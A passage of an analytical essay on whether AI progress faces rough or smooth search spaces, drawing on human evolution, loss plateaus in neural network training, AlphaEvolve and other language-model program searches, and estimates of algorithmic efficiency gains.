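A search would find linear returns like these on an even slope, so they don't show that the space is rough. The case for a steep region is that a modest change in brain design seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability. Human brains still look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and probably many smaller adjustments, but only humans developed science and industry.

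The fossil record may also make intelligence look easy to evolve only because nobody is there to study the fossils on planets where it never did. Yudkowsky gives the example of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. A few get lucky and open them all. Those few spend no longer, on average, on a lock that normally takes a hundred hours than on one that normally takes ten.

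This kind of luck would hide how hard some steps were, but it would also space the hard steps about evenly over the whole history of life. By this reasoning, a few million years is too short for a hard step to be plausible. Yudkowsky concludes that any hard steps came much earlier, perhaps with the first self-replicating life or the first multicellular organisms.

### Whether selection changed its target

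Selection pressure can shift from one trait to another even if the total stays the same, and Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened in human evolution. Once human ancestors did more with their brains, competition among them depended more on who had the better brain. Brain size could therefore have grown faster than linearly even if each unit of selection brought the same return. As he says, we then don't need to assume that improvements became easier to explain the record. The record still leaves little room for them to have become much harder.

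The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a stronger conclusion in his post *Takeoff Speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique by Richard Ngo, quotes his argument at length. A chimpanzee's life depends little on technology, science or accumulated culture, so evolution was not primarily selecting for the abilities behind them. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities may have been available for a long time without bringing much reproductive advantage. Selection can't favor abilities for their value to distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation.

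Suppose a breeder selects sheep for wool for fifty generations, and milk yield barely changes. The breeder then selects for milk, and the yield doubles in ten generations. A chart of milk yield alone shows a plateau and then a leap, although selection may have been able to raise the yield just as easily from the start. Christiano thinks something similar happened to human ancestors. He writes that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", while other measures can change very fast. He expects the usefulness of AI to improve much more steadily because developers will be selecting for it all along.

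If he is right, the human case doesn't test the premise, because the pressure on the relevant ability was not steady. His critics have questioned both parts of his argument.

Ngo gives a 50 per cent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. To explain why other animals never developed advanced cultural skills, he gives 45 per cent to Christiano's view that selection didn't directly favour these skills, 40 per cent to the possibility that they are not very useful until a species has good general and social skills, and 15 per cent to their being too complex for such species to acquire. Ngo calls these very rough estimates. If the second explanation is right, the steepness would come from the search space itself, because culture would become valuable only beyond some level of other abilities.

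A simple mechanism could produce this. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) learners for someone to get it wrong. The average is 10 learners at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent, so steady improvements in copying extend a skill's survival by larger and larger amounts. But skills differ in difficulty, and a species that has just become able to pass on fishing may be far from able to pass on house-building. The total stock of culture could therefore grow much more gradually than the calculation for one skill suggests.

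A second post, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, argues that the leap is still evidence of a steep slope or a cliff in the search space. Evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose very fast, the path must have crossed one. A search that aims directly for intelligence might be even more likely to find such places, because it looks for the direction of greatest improvement. A reader replied that selection may have started to favour general intelligence only very late and then made continuous progress that looks fast on an evolutionary timescale. In that case, we can infer little about AI from evolution either way.

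The reader's reply seems right about the shape of the curve. But whatever selection was favouring, a few million years of small genetic changes turned apes into animals capable of engineering. So there must be regions where small changes in design bring large gains in general ability, at least for a search like evolution. The human case doesn't show how long AI researchers will take to reach such a region, or whether they will cross it in one step or many.

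Christiano's expectation of steady progress also assumes that developers select for the right thing. In *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, Ngo points out that AI researchers have mostly optimised narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game. He adds that researchers can overlook important ideas for years, as they did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He puts the chance that humans will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement at 30 per cent. He finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

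Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and evolution then makes one small adjustment to the next generation. As *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains, such a process was bound to speed up sharply once each generation could build on what the previous one had learned. Developers don't train an AI system for billions of steps, then discard everything it learned and change only its starting point, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

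This explanation is persuasive and doesn't require a steep region in the space of brains, but it leaves open whether AI research has its own bottlenecks that could suddenly disappear. The human case remains weak evidence for the premise about steady pressure because there was only one leap, its cause is uncertain, and the pressure behind it almost certainly changed.

### Why training can stall and then drop

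The third search, training a neural network, is much easier to inspect. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training looks for weights that make the loss, a measure of the network's errors, as small as possible. In gradient descent, the computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step takes about the same amount of computation, so the pressure is steady if effort is measured in computation.

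Training can stall because the size of each adjustment depends on how steep the loss is at that point. At a saddle point, the loss is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like the middle of a mountain pass. Gradient descent moves very slowly nearby because there is almost no slope.

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the correct multiple is 1 and both weights start at 0.001, their product is 0.000001. Changing either weight affects the output only in proportion to the other, which is tiny, so the gradient is close to zero even though the network has learned almost nothing. The saddle is at a = b = 0, where the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

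If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the product p changes at the rate

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

When p is tiny, it grows at a rate proportional to its size. It therefore grows exponentially, but it starts so low that the loss hardly changes at first.

| Training time | Product of the weights (target: 1) | Share of the starting loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 100% |
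| 3 | 0.0004 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 74% |
| 7 | 0.55 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1% |

By time 5 the product has grown by a factor of more than 20,000, while the loss has fallen by only 4 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining loss disappears in the next three units of time. The loss curve therefore has a long plateau and then a sudden drop, even though the product follows the same simple equation throughout.

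*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The networks it studies have two layers of weights and only multiply and add, and they start with very small weights. They learn the relationship between inputs and outputs as a series of separate patterns, called modes. If a mode has strength σ and starts at a size of about ρ, training picks it up after a time of about

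log(1/ρ)/(2σ)

With ρ = 0.000001, a mode of strength 1 appears at about time 6.9 and one of strength 0.5 at about 13.8. In between, the network's predictions seem frozen near another saddle while the second mode grows but is still too small to notice. The wait at each saddle grows with log(1/ρ), but the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on ρ. Starting from ρ = 0.001 instead would halve the waits.

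The theorem describes very small starting weights, and *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* also simulates gradient descent with a step size of 0.002. With that step size, the two-weight example reaches half its target after about 3,450 steps. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes about 1,100 steps, and most of it happens in the middle of that period.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces research on such plateaus to 1995 studies in which small networks stalled before their internal units took on different roles. Later work linked the plateaus to redundant units. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks learn different patterns at different rates. More recent experiments found stepwise loss curves in several kinds of image-recognition network when researchers varied the size of the starting weights or a related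 setting.

### Hidden progress in larger networks

The loss can also drop suddenly without any single component changing suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Singh and colleagues on attention heads, which are components that draw on information from earlier in the text. They are part of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Some heads learn to continue repeated patterns. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in the text, these heads make "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". In controlled settings, many heads acquired this behaviour gradually, and their contributions largely added up, together producing the sudden drop in loss.

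A simple calculation shows how gradual contributions can do this. Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 words, and a word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The correct word starts level with the others, at 0.1 per cent. If the heads together steadily raise its score by one point every thousand training steps, its probability is only about 5 per cent after 4,000 steps, but 52 per cent after 7,000 and 96 per cent after 10,000.

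This makes it risky to infer a plateau in the search space from a plateau in performance, because a better measure may reveal a slope. Researchers who tracked the growing product in the two-weight network, or the contributions of individual heads in a transformer, would have much more warning of the drop than those who watched only the final result.

It is unclear how much of modern AI systems' training follows this pattern. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results cover linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones with specific training data. Proving that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout, especially in deeper networks, remained an open problem. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that theoretical explanations for transformers assume a simplified form of attention and starting weights close to zero.

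Random noise may also help. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that small disturbances let gradient methods leave many saddles efficiently, although training can still spend most of its time near a saddle. Practical training already has some noise because it calculates each step from a random sample of the data.

Some delayed improvements have no agreed cause. In grokking, a network performs well on its training examples long before it suddenly begins to handle new ones. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists several competing explanations, including the overall size of the weights and a change in the way the network learns. A model may also gain the ability to learn from examples in its input, then lose it as training continues.

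A drop in loss doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) analysed a minimal network whose training passes through plateaus and then a region close to the best solution, both shaped by saddles. With finite, noisy data, training can't settle at the theoretical optimum and ends in overfitting, where the network matches accidental features of its examples. Because the search follows the training loss, it goes past the best network on its path.

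Of the three searches, training gives the clearest evidence that steady effort can produce unsteady results, because the simplest cases have exact equations and anyone can repeat the runs. But a training run searches for weights within one design, while researchers search among designs, and each of their trials may be a whole training run. Researchers also decide when to stop, so a team that abandons a design during a long plateau will record it as a failure, even if the loss would have dropped a thousand steps later. But they can also avoid the plateau entirely by choosing larger starting weights or a different design. A large network also learns many things at once, and the separate drops in its loss may combine into a smooth curve.

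## Why roughness depends on who is searching

Choosing larger starting weights can remove a training plateau without changing the task the network has to learn. In that case the plateau depended on the search method, and local optima and gentle slopes can depend on it too. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of a landscape as a set of possible solutions, a rule for which solutions are neighbours, and a function that scores each solution. The neighbour rule comes from the searcher's available moves, and somebody has to choose the score, so a set of designs is rough or smooth only once both are fixed.

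Imagine a joint made of a bolt and a nut, each with either an imperial or a metric thread. Two imperial parts hold 2 tonnes, two metric parts hold 3 tonnes, and a mixed pair holds nothing. A mechanic who replaces one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never move on from the imperial pair, because replacing either part leaves a joint that holds nothing. A mechanic who can replace both parts at once can go straight to the metric pair, so the imperial pair is a local optimum only for the first mechanic. With more parts, the second mechanic would have many more combinations to test at each step.

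The first mechanic can also escape by describing the joint differently, with one setting for the bolt's thread and another for whether the nut matches it. The four possible joints are the same, but changing the first setting now changes both the bolt and the nut, so a single change leads from 2 tonnes to 3.

Roughness also depends on how designs are scored. If an inspector records only whether a joint holds 3 tonnes, the imperial pair and both mixed pairs get the same failing score, so a mechanic who accepts neutral changes can drift from the imperial pair to a mixed pair and then to the metric one. Pass-or-fail scoring turns the valley into a plateau, which is harmless with two parts. But if twenty parts all had to be metric, the plateau would contain about a million designs, and their scores wouldn't show which changes led toward the all-metric design.

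### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Yudkowsky used chess in 2008 to argue that slope also depends on the searcher. A commenter, Michael Vassar, had observed that people seem to rise through the chess ranks in proportion to the hours they study, while a search program usually needs exponentially more computing time for the same gains. Vassar found this bizarre, but Yudkowsky thought it natural because, in his view, IBM's Deep Blue computer searched the raw game tree, while the world champion Garry Kasparov searched the regularities of chess.

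The game tree contains every possible move, every reply, and so on. If there are b moves worth considering at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions. *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) says that Deep Blue's methods for skipping unpromising moves left perhaps four or five per turn. Each further turn therefore required four or five times as much computation, and ten further turns would have required between one million and ten million times as much. IBM doubled the machine's speed between its two matches against Kasparov, which extended its search by at most half a turn.

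A strong chess player can often judge a position without searching the tree of moves. For example, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board cannot win if the enemy king holds the corner where the pawn would promote and the bishop cannot attack that corner. Someone who knows this sees the draw at once, while a program that only counts pieces could search dozens of moves ahead and still rate the position as winning.

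Yudkowsky contrasts two searchers in the same game, one whose gains grow logarithmically with extra effort and one whose gains grow linearly. But the two kinds of effort differ, since Kasparov's years of study improved his own ability, while Deep Blue's extra speed let it search more during a game. Vassar's observation was also informal.

Deep Blue also used chess knowledge to guide its search. Simon and Seirawan note that Kasparov and the grandmasters watching the second match saw a qualitative change in its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of positions. They attribute most of the improvement to chess knowledge, including a library of openings with probably tens of thousands of game trees. This weakens the contrast between the two players but supports the underlying point, because Deep Blue apparently gained more from chess knowledge than from faster search.

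Yudkowsky took the idea further in his debate with Hanson, recorded in their book. He said an insight can let a searcher "fly through, or teleport through, the solution space" instead of searching it by hand. For an AI between Deep Blue and Kasparov, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make improvement only ten times as fast. If the same power law held throughout, doubling the computing power would speed up progress by 19 per cent.

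### How a language model searches for programs

Researchers have since built searchers that combine trial and error with knowledge of the subject. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

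1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Have a language model propose a change to the parent.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the scoring function measuring fitness. But the mutations are far from blind. A language model can propose a known technique from numerical analysis in one step, even if it takes forty lines of code, whereas a search that altered one character at a time would have to pass through thousands of programs that don't run.

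Liu and colleagues define one program as a neighbour of another if the language model produced the first from the second. Replacing the model, or even rewording the prompt, therefore changes which programs are neighbours.

*Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) contrasts search by a language model with Kauffman's NK model, which takes the neighbourhood as fixed. A language model's proposals are partly random and depend on what the prompt contains, and some systems also adapt during the search. The landscape can therefore change as the search proceeds.

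### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

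Saving even one multiplication matters because a method for small matrices can be applied to blocks of larger ones. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five rounds, a method with 49 multiplications per round needs 49⁵, or about 282 million, in total. A method with 48 needs about 255 million, which is 10 per cent fewer.

For 56 years, nobody found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of real numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, at least with a method that still works when the entries are themselves smaller matrices. During that time, an AI system found a method that uses 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later found one that uses 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

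AlphaEvolve searched among programs that look for multiplication methods, rather than among the methods themselves, which are the obvious space to search. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for such sums using gradient descent. After 15 mutations, the program had a different optimiser, different starting values, added noise, and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole or half values.

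Novikov and colleagues scored each program on the fewest multiplications it reached and on the share of random starts that reached that number. The second measure helps because the number of multiplications can only change in whole steps. A program that reaches 49 from one start in fifty would tie on the first measure with a program that reaches it from one in five. The second measure ranks the latter higher, so the score can improve gradually even while the number of multiplications stays the same.

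AlphaEvolve reduced the lowest known number of multiplications by one to three for 14 of the 16 matrix sizes reported, and equalled the record for the other two. One of those was 3 × 3, where the record is 23 and nobody knows the true minimum. For some sizes, the search did better when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

The 56 years are weak evidence of how steep the slope was, because there is no record of how much effort mathematicians put into the step or whether that effort was steady. But the change of search space shows that an obstacle in one description of a problem may be easier to pass in another.

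AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Nine of the improvements that Novikov and colleagues illustrate changed the record by 0.0005 to 1.5 per cent. Many of the old records may have been close to the optimum, so small gains don't necessarily mean the search was weak.

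For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve produced a series of search programs, each starting from the best construction found so far and running for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. The early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones at fine-tuning. Kauffman and Levin had expected a similar shift from long jumps to small steps. AlphaEvolve found this shift on its own, so its neighbourhood changed as its constructions improved.

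### Stalls and lucky runs

These records show what the search found but include little about the many attempts along the way. Liu and colleagues mapped such attempts for six tasks and six language models that are now old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each run kept a population of 20 programs and used up to 2,000 evaluations. The landscapes were rugged, especially in tasks such as packing bins and planning delivery routes, and typically had many local optima with similar scores.

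The distribution of scores varied greatly between tasks. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80 per cent of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. In the task of finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98 per cent were far from the best score, because even a small change to a formula can greatly alter its predictions. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and almost none fell in between, so a chart of the best score over time would probably show a plateau and then a jump.

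These maps cover only the programs that the searches visited. The range of scores also depends on the worst program, so one terrible attempt can make all the others look good. The study is therefore better evidence that such searches are rugged than of how rugged they are.

Ellis and Castro of IBM Research ran more than 760 searches of 60 attempts each. Their GAMBLe framework divides a system into a generator that writes programs, an assessor that scores them, a mechanism that selects parents and builds prompts, and a budget of attempts. The generator can be one language model or several working together.

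For each prompt, a generator has some chance of producing each possible program. The assessor scores these programs, so each prompt has some chance of leading to each score. Ellis and Castro call this map from prompts to scores the effective landscape. Because it depends on the generator, two models working on the same problem can have different landscapes. A model has reached a barrier if it has no chance of writing a better program from its current prompt, but another model might get past the same barrier easily.

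They distinguish five situations:

| Limiting factor | What is happening | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | No prompt would lead the model to a good enough program | A different model |
| Mechanism | The model could write a better program, but never gets the right prompt | Different parents or prompts |
| Budget | The search would get there with more attempts | More attempts |
| Assessor | Better and worse programs get the same score | A more detailed score |
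| Saturation | The search is close to the best that this combination can reach | A different combination |

A chart of the best score can look equally flat in all five cases, so a flat chart alone is not enough to identify roughness. The stalled search may need a new model, a better scoring method or just another thousand attempts.

One of the test problems was to pack up to 10,000 small tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI that anyone can download, settled at a score of about 44 out of 100 under all three mechanisms tested. Several versions of eb1, an unreleased system that combines models, often stopped near 44 too. This suggests that some local optima are common to many searchers. But two of the eb1 versions reached median scores of 68 to 71 with a mechanism that keeps several separate populations and changes strategy when progress stops.

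Some runs also showed signs of plateaus. In one run, 53 programs had exactly the same score. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored above zero in only 4 of 20 runs, although its scores in those runs reached more than 66.

A small constant chance per attempt could produce that result. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

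If 20 per cent of 60-attempt runs succeed, p is about 1 in 270, and a run of 1,000 attempts would succeed 98 per cent of the time. The real attempts were not independent, since each prompt included earlier programs, but the calculation shows how too few attempts can make a plateau look like a permanent barrier.

Earlier programs also affect later ones. Ellis and Castro prove that, under mild assumptions, the best score so far alone does not determine the chance of improving on it. Two runs may have the same best score but different histories in their prompts, much as Lenski's populations looked alike before one evolved the ability to use citrate. When final scores cluster around 44 and 72, no run scores near the average of 58.

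### Stronger models and better scores

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve performed better as they improved the language model inside it. Its predecessor, FunSearch, had not benefited from larger models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. FunSearch could evolve only one function of up to 20 lines and gave the model little context besides earlier solutions, so a stronger model may have had no way to use its additional knowledge.

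Ellis and Castro's results were less orderly. When the mechanism always built on the best program so far, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a median score of 21.5 on the packing problem, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B had 45. A mechanism that revises its own search strategy raised Claude's median by 46 points, while the one with separate populations lowered it by 5. So general ability was a poor guide to which model would do best, and the ranking depended on the rest of the system.

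The two findings are compatible, because a stronger model may help on average, or over thousands of attempts, and still do worse on a single problem when given only 60 attempts. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system, also suggests that the model is only part of the explanation. In its developers' own comparison, the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and openly available models gave good results for their cost.

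No choice of model or mechanism helped on another of Ellis and Castro's problems. It asked for the shortest path that visits every open cell of a grid and has a sequence of moves that reads the same in both directions. In 286 runs with ten generators, the systems wrote more than 120,000 programs, and every one scored zero. Many programs were based on correct reasoning about the symmetry, but a path that covered 90 per cent of the cells scored the same as one that covered none.

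Ellis and Castro blame the assessor and recommend partial credit, though they didn't test it. Partial credit would give the search a direction, but it can also create new traps. If the score rewards covering cells, a search may settle on paths that cover nearly all of them but can't be made symmetrical without starting again.

Finding a score that guides a search to useful solutions can take a long search too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that best guided it to valid solutions. A chart of the final run leaves out that work. If the chart included it as search effort, progress would look slower and probably more uneven.

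The score also has to be reliable. Mathematical results must be completely correct, so Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof a computer can check or an expert who can certify the result. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded the numbers to exact values so that a tiny numerical error couldn't pass as a discovery.

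Computing time limits evaluation less than it did. Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate, whereas FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. But they exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve's practical successes, such as scheduling work in data centres and speeding up the training of the models behind it, are in areas where a computer can measure the result. They provide little evidence about research whose value takes years to judge.

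### Whether better searchers make the space smoother

Roughness may matter less as searchers improve, since a good enough searcher can go round the obstacles. For that to happen, searchers must not only get faster but also improve more where progress is hard than where it is already easy.

Suppose a field has 100 easy improvements left, followed by 10 hard ones. Each easy improvement currently takes a week, and each hard one takes 50 weeks.

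| Searcher | Time per easy improvement | Time per hard improvement | Slowdown at the boundary | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present searcher | 1 week | 50 weeks | 50-fold | 600 weeks |
| 10 times faster at both | 0.1 weeks | 5 weeks | 50-fold | 60 weeks |
| 10 times faster at easy ones, twice as fast at hard ones | 0.1 weeks | 25 weeks | 250-fold | 260 weeks |
| Twice as fast at easy ones, 50 times faster at hard ones | 0.5 weeks | 1 week | 2-fold | 60 weeks |

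A searcher that is ten times faster at everything reaches the same slowdown sooner. One that is faster mainly at the easy work finishes in less than half the time, but the space is five times as rough for it as before. The space becomes smoother only for the last searcher, which takes exactly as long as the second one. So you can't tell from total speed whether a space has become smoother.

There is evidence for more than one of these patterns. Knowledge of chess seems to help most where searching the raw tree takes the most computation, which is closest to the last row. Ellis and Castro's results look more like the third, because the best searcher quickly exhausted the easy problem but not the harder ones. On a knapsack problem, eb1 typically reached the top score on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 12 to 39 attempts, depending on the mechanism. On the packing problem,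 eb1 led the field but stopped at about 82, and on the grid problem no system made any progress. However, eb1 does an unknown amount of computation within each attempt, so the systems may not have used equal computation.

A better searcher may also leave the old space, as AlphaEvolve did when it searched for programs instead of multiplication methods. Earlier progress was then almost useless for forecasting, because it came from people searching a different space with different moves. One success in the new space doesn't establish its slope either. The space may contain many more improvements of the same kind, or the search may already have found most of the easy ones.

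Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Their results could help to measure that slope, but only if customers also record failed attempts and the effort spent on each attempt.

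## How unevenly AI methods have improved

Researchers rarely publish their failed attempts or how long their successes took. Slope is gain divided by effort, but for most of AI's history only the gain was recorded. Even so, if a few changes account for most of the gains, that would be one sign of an uneven space.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a method from 2020 needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train a language model to a given loss, and a method from 2023 needs 10¹⁹. Efficiency has then risen tenfold in three years, an average of about 2.15 times a year. Two years without progress followed by a tenfold gain in the third would give the same average.

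Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated such an average from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 5 months multiplies efficiency by about 17 million, while halving every 14 months multiplies it by about 380.

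### A few changes and most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes had produced the gain, which they put at 22,000-fold based on Ho's estimate. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a modern system with an older one. Using a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss after each swap.

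| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Simplified rescaling (RMSNorm) | Standard rescaling (LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
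| Best schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

The components also produced a smaller gain together than their individual gains predicted. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. For four refinements made after the first transformers, the prediction was 3.55× and the result was 1.33×, although a different way of reading the training curves gives 2.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. As in Kauffman's NK model, the value of one part depends on the others. But these interactions only made good changes less valuable, so they don't establish that the space has many local optima.

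The total at small scale is a factor of about 76, including generous estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs across a range of sizes. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one unit at a time and was common in language modelling before the transformer. For each design, they fitted the curve

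L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

That small difference matters more as budgets grow. With a thousand times as much compute, the removable part of the transformer's loss falls by a factor of 1.9. The LSTM needs 1,000^(0.093/0.067), or about 15,000, times as much compute for the same improvement, so the transformer's advantage grows about fifteenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77. An early transformer without the later refinements had an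 exponent of 0.089, so the refinements hardly changed how the design scaled.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised researchers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute would go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to it. At 10¹⁹ operations there is almost no gain, so a team that compared the rules only at that scale would have found little reason to switch. The gain is 1.8-fold at 10²¹ operations and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

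The gains combine as follows at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for leading models in 2023. The factors multiply, so each change's share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
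| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88 per cent of the gain. Ho's total is 6.5 times larger, though, and the difference may come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody tested. Even if it all came from small improvements, the two large changes would make up more than 70 per cent of the total.

The shares are more reliable than the total. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the total in every case tried. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam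 for transformers, but later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then Chinchilla's, but it is not known whether the developers of many models did so.

### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

A leap like this can look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. As models get larger, the same transformer design beats the LSTM by more each year, even without any new inventions. They calculate that an unchanging transformer design, trained with more compute each year, would seem to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

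So part of Ho's smooth trend may reflect one discovery and a steady rise in spending. Parker Whitfill, whose criticism Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that the estimate is too high, perhaps by a factor of ten over the whole period, because large budgets and efficient methods tended to occur together in the historical data.

The measured gain also depends on what counts as efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. In a post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach puts the gain over the same seven years at a factor of only about 30, counting arithmetic operations and holding the data and model size fixed. The figure rises to about 300 when he includes better data and better use of it.

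| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations at the compute of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | The same innovations at about 10¹⁸ operations | 1.6× |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | GPT-2, operations only, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
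| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2, training time, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |

Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also arrives at a factor of 2.5 a year for GPT-2. But Karpathy measures cost, which also falls when hardware gets cheaper, and he uses a different test of quality.

Although both figures are 1.6, they differ for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. Gundlach's experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 over that period, while the GPT-2 figures imply 6.8. He suspects that some of the tricks used on GPT-2 work only on models of that size, and that his experiments missed some innovations.

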